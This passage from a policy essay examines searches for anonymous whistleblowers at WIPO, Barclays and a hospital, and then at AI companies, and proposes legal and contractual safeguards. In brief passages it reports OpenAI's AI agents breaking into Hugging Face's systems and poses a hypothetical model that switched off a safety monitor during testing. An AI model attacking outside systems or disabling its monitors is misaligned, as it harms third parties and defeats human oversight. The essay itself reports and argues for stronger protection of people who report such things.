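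On 5 August 2016 the chairs of two WIPO governing bodies closed the DNA and contract cases with no further action, and nobody was penalised. WIPO's *Report* (2016) on a meeting the following month records that governments disagreed about this. Pakistan's delegation said that many questions about the DNA were still unanswered because investigators had received too little cooperation. Singapore's delegation supported closing both cases, and Bangladesh's argued that it would be wrong to blame anyone when OIOS had not tied any individual to particular wrongdoing. WIPO announced that its member states had unanimously agreed on 7 October to end their discussions.

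In the *U.S. Statement at the WIPO General Assembly on Review of the OIOS Report* (2016), American diplomats objected that the chairs had closed the investigation before most member states had adequate access to the report. Pakistan's delegation complained that ambassadors who wanted to read it had to sign confidentiality agreements and hand over their phones. According to Fox News, Gurry had held an uncensored copy since May, which included the names of witnesses against him.

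That would worry anyone thinking of giving evidence in a future case. The Register (2015) reported that WIPO's Staff Council had already asked in 2015 what protection witnesses would have. Germany's delegation pointed out that staff could not report retaliation independently inside the agency, because every channel, including the ethics office, answered to the Director General.

WIPO paid a six-figure settlement to one of the three staff members, who in return dropped a criminal complaint and several internal cases. Gurry denied that the settlement's main aim was to keep the DNA case quiet, and OIOS found no evidence that it broke WIPO's rules. The United States also withheld 15% of its contributions in 2015 and 2016 over whistleblower protection, but this had little effect because WIPO earns most of its money from patent fees. Member states then tightened the rules for investigating senior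 officials (Intellectual Property Watch, *WIPO Assembly Adopts Revisions For Stronger Oversight, Protection Of Whistleblowers*, 2016).

A larger maximum penalty would have made no difference at WIPO, because the investigators could not compel the Swiss police to talk and so had nobody to punish.

### Whether staff still report after a search

If searches frighten staff, reports or confidence should fall once a search becomes public. Barclays' published figures do not show such a fall, but they would be unlikely to show one even if it had happened.

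The Barclays search became public in April 2017. In the bank's staff survey that year, 83% agreed that it was safe to speak up, two percentage points more than in 2016, according to Barclays' *Environmental Social Governance Report 2017*. The share who said they could report dishonest or unethical practices without fear stayed at 86%.

This does not prove that the search did no harm. Barclays surveyed all its employees in 2016 but only a quarter at a time in 2017, so the first group probably answered before the news broke. Staff had also become happier with the bank in general. The share who would recommend it as a place to work rose by six points, so confidence about speaking up might have risen more without the search. The question was also about each person's own part of the business, and someone can trust their manager and still not dare to accuse the chief executive. Finally, people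 who distrust their employer may not admit it in the employer's survey.

Counts of reports are even harder to interpret. Barclays opened 52 whistleblowing cases in 2022, down 61% from 134 the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. The bank attributed the fall to several factors, including the pandemic. A search six years earlier is unlikely to have caused such a sudden drop. Fewer cases could mean less wrongdoing, less trust, or a narrower view of what counts as whistleblowing. In that year's staff survey, 83% of respondents again said it was safe to speak up. Thirteen of the new cases were complaints of retaliation, and the bank substantiated none of the retaliation complaints it closed that year.

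Cathy James ran Public Concern at Work, a whistleblowing charity that advised Barclays staff among others. In April 2017 she told The Guardian (*Barclays whistleblower case sparks call*) that more potential whistleblowers were calling its helpline and more City firms were asking how to write internal guidelines. She could not say whether this reflected greater confidence or just greater interest from the regulator.

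Doctors at West Suffolk told the Doctors' Association UK that they were still too afraid to raise concerns about patient safety. People who contact a campaigning organisation are likely to be among the most worried, so their accounts cannot show how common the fear was. Inspectors and Outram heard similar accounts from staff, but none of this evidence separates the effect of the search from the effect of the hospital's other treatment of whistleblowers.

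Figures on anonymity are only indirect evidence of whether employers are deterred. The FCA received 292 whistleblowing reports in the last quarter of 2024, and the whistleblower gave a name in 70% of them, according to Radmore's *Nearly 300 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2024*. By contrast, most reports to the hotlines NAVEX runs for employers are anonymous. People may trust a regulator with their names more than they trust an employer. But the two groups work in different countries and industries, and some of those who go to the FCA may already have left the firm.

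A better test would be to ask staff the same question before and after a search became public, both at that employer and at similar ones that had not searched. Researchers could also tell a randomly chosen half of the participants in an experiment that a company had once tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, then ask all of them whether they would report a fraud there. That would isolate the effect of knowing about a search, though people might not act as they say they would.

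### Personal penalties or routine disclosure

Hyogo is the only employer in these cases whose later behaviour is well documented, and criticism alone does not seem to have deterred it. Two months after two inquiries condemned the search, the prefecture asked the police to find out who was behind another leak. Saito had paid no fine over the search, however, so the case provides little evidence of whether a fine would have been a deterrent.

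The main argument for personal penalties is that they fall on the person who decides to search. A chief executive may treat a company fine as a business expense, but a fine on another chief executive is a warning. Regulators can strengthen the warning by bringing cases often. When the SEC announced the HomeStreet penalty, the head of its whistleblower office said it was the second case that week against a company that had obstructed former employees. Personal penalties also create no paperwork for the many employers that never search.

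A regulator can punish a search for a whistleblower only if it learns of the search and can show who ordered it. Harsher penalties also give employers a stronger reason to hide the search, and perhaps to look for whoever revealed it.

Routine disclosure, such as the annual reports that UK regulators required from Barclays until the end of 2020, is meant to raise the chance of discovery rather than the size of the fine. If it raised that chance from 25% to 75%, the expected cost of Staley's fines would triple to about £481,800, or 10.5% of his income. To triple it through larger fines alone, both regulators would have had to move from level 2 to level 4. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the chance of being caught deters people more than severe punishment does. Executives may respond differently from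 the offenders in that research, but they are at least as able to judge their chance of being caught.

Having to disclose a search can also stop people whom a penalty would not deter because they do not realise they are doing anything wrong. If Staley had needed to record his request with Compliance, he would have learned on 11 July 2016 that the letter was still a whistleblowing report.

The main weakness of disclosure is that a search hidden from Compliance also stays out of the annual report. A report that goes only to a regulator does not reassure staff, who never see it. Regulators can also fail to keep secrets. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Anonymous Barclays Whistleblower* recounts that in 2018 the official who handles complaints against the FCA told it to apologise for breaching the confidentiality of a Royal Bank of Scotland whistleblower. Employers should therefore disclose the number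 of attempts, the reasons for them and who approved them, but nothing that could identify a whistleblower. They could also publish the number of attempts.

In these cases, searches were usually discovered by luck, so requiring employers to disclose them would probably deter more searches than larger fines would. But the requirement needs a personal penalty for anyone who conceals a search. That penalty would be easier to enforce than one for the search itself, because the regulator would only have to decide whether an executive knew of a search and left it out of the report, not whether the executive had misunderstood a telephone call.

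Protecting staff who know about a search may be the easiest way to make its discovery more likely. A security officer or technician who reports a search is also a whistleblower, and employers could say so in their policies and give such staff a direct route to an independent director. With these measures, the Barclays board might have learned of the search in July 2016, before the postage details arrived.

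## How searches could be deterred at AI companies

In February 2026, Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that security staff at OpenAI use a custom version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, to look quickly for the source of a leak. Her account is based on one source.

When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It has plenty to search, since former employees cited in Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* said that everyone at the company constantly used Slack to discuss their work.

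The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and includes no comment from the company. It is also not publicly known who may use the tool, whether anyone reviews the queries, or whether the tool can read reports that staff send through the company's anonymous channel. That access would matter most to a whistleblower, because a tool that matches a news article to its likely source would work just as well on an anonymous report.

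### The inquiry into the Astra article

On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. Safety researchers read that reasoning to check what a model is planning, so the article concerned safety as well as trade secrets.

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal account. Security staff called three safety researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to an outside safety researcher. It dismissed them on 1 October and said in a statement, quoted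 in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), that they had broken "the trust essential to our work".

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, they say that they do not know who was, and that the article damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor.

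Each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked METR to examine a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Mikita Balesni said the company thought he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the message within minutes of opening it by accident.

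OpenAI has not published its evidence. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR. But in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was part of the complaint. OpenAI said in an internal memo it gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

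Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. It is also uncertain whether the inquiry was a search for a whistleblower, because nobody has publicly identified the article's source or that person's motive. It is not known whether security staff used the ChatGPT tool.

Even so, an inquiry into who had talked to a journalist ended with OpenAI dismissing three people whom it has not publicly accused of doing so. Officials in Hyogo similarly searched a computer to identify an author, then disciplined him partly for other things they found on it. OpenAI could reply that an investigator who finds a real breach cannot ignore it. But remaining employees know only that three safety researchers lost their jobs because of a search for a source, and Korbak and his colleagues say people they used to work with are now afraid to speak.

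OpenAI had dismissed people over leaks before, as The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was dismissed in April 2024, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Meta dismissed about 20 employees in February 2025 for sharing confidential information, after news stories about its internal meetings and unannounced products. The disclosures behind those stories look more like ordinary leaks than whistleblowing.

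### Why cheap searches are harder to deter

The searches at Barclays and West Suffolk involved many people, any of whom could have refused to help or told someone, and at West Suffolk some did. A chatbot query needs only one person and may take minutes, whereas Staley's colleagues had a day to stop his first attempt. With so few witnesses, discovery is less likely, so a fine would have to be much larger to have the same expected cost. A query is also so cheap that somebody might well run one over a mildly embarrassing report, for which few employers would hire a handwriting expert.

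The tool's list of people who opened a file would also leave out anyone who heard the facts over lunch or read them on a colleague's screen. West Suffolk's list of people who opened a patient's record had the same weakness. If the tool compares a report with Slack messages, the closest matches will often be people who have already complained openly about the subject, as three of West Suffolk's suspects had.

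A computer search is easier to control in one respect, because software can record every question and answer. But that record deters nobody if the security department can delete it or is the only one that reads it.

### The companies' reasons, and the reply

AI companies have better reasons to investigate leaks than Barclays or the hospital had. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without its developer's safeguards. Spying by insiders is also a risk. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting it.

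The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others raised the same concern when lobbying against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

This argument works for stolen weights but not for most safety reports. An employee can report that the company skipped a test without explaining how the model works. An anonymous report to the company's own channel doesn't expose a secret to anyone outside. For reports to the government, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already allows people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who discloses one to a journalist, and the companies' argument is strongest in that case.

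A company also needs whistleblowers for its own security. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not doing enough to secure its models. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives told them testing had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report. AsiaOne cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Before raising a similar concern today, an employee may think about what the security department can read.

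A company can often protect a secret without finding the person who revealed it. It can work out which file the information came from, see how many people could open it, and restrict access. If it still wants to identify the person after that, it should be able to say what further harm this would prevent.

### What AI whistleblower laws say about searches

None of the AI-specific whistleblower laws in California or the European Union expressly forbids searches, and neither does the main proposal in the US Congress. Japan's Article 11-3 does forbid searches, and it could cover staff at the Tokyo offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if they reported a breach of a law on Japan's list.

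California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing searches for anonymous whistleblowers. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to give certain employees a way to report catastrophic risks anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month and brief its officers and directors every quarter, but it may leave out any whom the report accuses. A company that tried to identify people who used this channel would struggle to call it anonymous. That argument is untested, and the Act does not mention searches.

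SB 53 also bans retaliation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on a product team who notices the same danger as a safety researcher may therefore have no claim under the Act. A company cannot tell which of them wrote an anonymous report, so it should assume the Act applies.

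California's general whistleblower law covers more people. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a superior, and employees whose employer believes they have done so. A suspect like Dr C might have a claim under it even if she had written nothing. Another state law limits when employers can ask to see personal messages, which would include Signal chats. It exempts messages that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, so OpenAI's requests in September were not necessarily unlawful.

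The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A regulator could argue that a search hinders reporting or breaches the duty of confidentiality, as in any other industry. Data protection law may be the more immediate obstacle to a tool like OpenAI's, because an employer would struggle to show that reading thousands of people's messages to find one author was necessary. It is unclear how far either law helps an employee in San Francisco.

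US federal protection is still only a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would ban retaliation against people who report dangers or security weaknesses in AI, including dangers that break no existing law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue for widening the current proposals. They describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. This difficulty is also a reason to ban searches, since an employer that never learns who wrote a report cannot punish the author for it.

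SEC Rule 21F-17, which the SEC used against HomeStreet, applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 under the rule over its severance agreements. Anthropic took on further duties when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to let employees raise concerns about accounting anonymously, and forbids the company from retaliating against those who report fraud on shareholders. The listing also makes a safety report more likely to count as a report about securities. If a company tells investors that it tests its models thoroughly, an employee who reports that it does not may be describing a misleading statement to shareholders.

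| Law | What it offers an anonymous whistleblower | Does it forbid a search? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | An anonymous channel at large developers; a ban on retaliation | Not expressly, though a search may defeat the duty to provide the channel |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Confidentiality; a ban on retaliation | Not expressly, though it may count as hindering a report |
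| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A federal ban on retaliation | No, though a threatening search might count as retaliation |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A ban on impeding communication with the SEC | Possibly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (listed companies) | An anonymous channel for accounting concerns; a ban on retaliation | Not expressly |

### What the companies promise

Where the law doesn't cover a situation, an employee has to rely on the company's own whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published one in October 2024. The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated it, following similar steps by Anthropic. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

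Most such policies center on a promise not to retaliate. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, offered staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the officer in charge. It did not include a promise that nobody would try to identify the person who reported. A company could therefore run an anonymous report through a search tool, learn the author's name, do nothing further, and truthfully say that it had not retaliated.

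An employee who wants to know how safe a channel is should look for a sentence like this one in the current policy:

> Nobody acting for the company will try to identify the author of an anonymous report, whether by searching messages or access logs, comparing writing styles, or investigating a leak of the same facts.

A company is most likely to leave out the last clause. Without it, the security department can find the author without breaking the promise, because a press article often contains the same facts as an earlier report. The policy should also specify who can make an exception and on what evidence. Barclays' policy did so, but Staley never went to the people who could have refused him.

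### An example: the report and the article

Suppose twelve people at an AI company test a new model before its release. An anonymous report through the internal channel then alleges that the model switched off a monitor during one test, and that the head of research left this out of the safety summary. Nine days later a news site publishes the same facts, along with a detail of the model's design that the company considers a trade secret. The security department wants to give the article to a tool like OpenAI's.

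The company should deal with the allegation first. The whistleblowing team tells an independent director about the report and keeps it from the head of research. Someone from outside the research department compares the test records with the summary to check whether the model switched off the monitor, which doesn't require knowing who wrote the report. If the allegation is true, the company corrects the summary and decides whether the release can go ahead.

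The security department may ask for an inquiry into the source of the article, but only the independent director should be able to approve it, with advice from outside lawyers. Security staff don't know that the anonymous report exists, and nobody should tell them, so every request to trace an article's source has to go to the director. If only the sensitive requests did, security staff could tell from a referral that somebody had made a report.

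The director should refuse to let anyone trace the facts that appear in both texts. Before the article, each of the twelve had about an 8% chance of being the report's author, assuming that one of them wrote it and that all were equally likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report's author also spoke to the journalist. If the tool correctly names one of the twelve as the journalist's source, that person's chance of having written the report rises to 50%, while each of the others' falls to less than 5%. Searching for the source would therefore also help identify the report's author, even if nobody asked the tool about the report. The FCA made the same objection to Staley's claim that he could pursue whoever wrote one Barclays letter without pursuing whoever wrote the other.

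The design detail is different because it was not in the report. The company may try to protect that detail, as long as its questions are about files, not people.

**What may anyone ask the tool?**

| Question | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the article are confidential? | Yes | It shows whether there is a secret to protect |
| Which files contain the design detail, and how many people can open them? | Yes, as a number without names | It shows where to restrict access |
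| Did any account copy an unusually large number of files? | Yes, with the answer going only to the outside lawyers | It may reveal a theft that would matter without the article |
| Who opened the file with the test result? | No | It narrows down the report's author |
| Can you rule out the twelve testers? | No | If it cannot, they become the suspects |
| Whose messages resemble the article or the report? | No | It singles out people who complained openly |
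| Who has been in touch with journalists, regulators or outside safety groups? | No | It discourages lawful reports |

The company should build these limits into the tool, which should have no access to the anonymous channel or its login records. An instruction not to look there is weaker, because whoever gives it can withdraw it.

If 400 people could open the file with the design detail, the inquiry should probably end there, and the company can cut the number to 40. If one account copied the model's weights the night before the article appeared, the company has to find out who was using that account, just as it would if there had been no report. Outside investigators can do this, but they should look only at the copying. If they find that one of the twelve did it, the company can act on proof of theft, but nobody may ask that person about the anonymous report.

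The log should contain the exact wording of each question, who asked it and when, who approved it, which material the tool searched, and what it answered. It should also include questions that the tool or the director refused. Because an answer may contain names, the outside lawyers should hold the full log, and the security department should keep only a record that it asked.

The other independent directors hear about the inquiry immediately. The company can use the anonymous channel to tell the person who filed the report that it is looking into the article but not trying to identify anyone. SB 53 may require it to send that person monthly updates anyway. All staff should know, before a leak happens, what security can and cannot search after one. A message sent only to the twelve testers would look like an accusation.

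Refusing to search also protects the company. If it later dismisses one of the twelve for poor work, it can show that the managers who made the decision did not know who had written the report, a defence it would lose by searching.

### Which Barclays measures carry over

No regulator equivalent to the FCA or the PRA imposes such rules on AI companies. The companies could still begin most of the measures that regulators required of Barclays, but some would have little effect unless someone outside the company could check compliance or punish violations.

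| Measure | Can the company adopt it alone? | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Written approval before any search | Yes | Limits built into the tool |
| A record of every request, including refused ones | Yes | A copy held by an outside auditor or law firm |
| A yearly count of searches | Yes, by publishing it | A law that requires the count |
| A director who certifies that the count is complete | Yes | A law that penalises a false certificate |
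| Cuts to an executive's pay | Yes | A clause in the executive's contract |
| Fines on an executive | No | A law |

An outside auditor could do part of a regulator's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They mainly assess models, but a contract could also let them, or a separate auditor, read the log of leak searches. The auditor would need the right to report problems to the independent directors, and a guarantee that the company could not end the contract in response. Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to restrict METR's access, though OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation.

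Contracts can also penalise the person who orders a search. AI companies pay senior staff largely in shares, and OpenAI once used those shares to put pressure on departing staff. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A board could instead write executives' contracts so that anyone who orders an unapproved search, or hides one, forfeits shares they have not yet received. Such a clause could cost an executive a lot. Barclays cut Staley's bonus by £500,000, which was more than either regulator's fine but less than the two fines combined. The weakness is that the board has to enforce the clause against its own chief executive.

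California's SB 53 may let AI companies make a promise not to search for whistleblowers legally binding. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million if they don't follow it. If a company included a ban on searches in its framework, the state's attorney general could arguably enforce the ban. A company that is confident it will never search would risk little by including one.

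The attorney general has already been willing to act without a specialised AI regulator. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. The case is not about whistleblowers, but a settlement could require OpenAI to report each year on any searches for them, as the PRA required of Barclays. The state has a reason to ask for such reports because unheeded staff warnings would be relevant to the case.

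Other gaps need legislation. A technician who sees an executive run an improper search is probably not a "covered employee" under SB 53, because the technician's job has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law may not help either, since it protects reports of illegal acts and the search may be legal. A short amendment could close both gaps by forbidding searches without justifiable grounds, as Japan does, and protecting anyone who reports one. It should also penalise executives who conceal a search, which Japan's law does not.

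A state amendment might not last. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws. Whether SB 53's protections for employees would survive depends on the bill's final wording, so a company's contracts with its staff and auditors may outlast the state law.

The easiest measure is for a company to write down what staff may tell outsiders. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to do this so that nobody would have to guess, and the company told staff that it strongly agreed with the group's recommendations. Clear rules would help a company discipline someone who had given away a secret, and would make it harder to single out an employee first and then look for a rule that person had broken.
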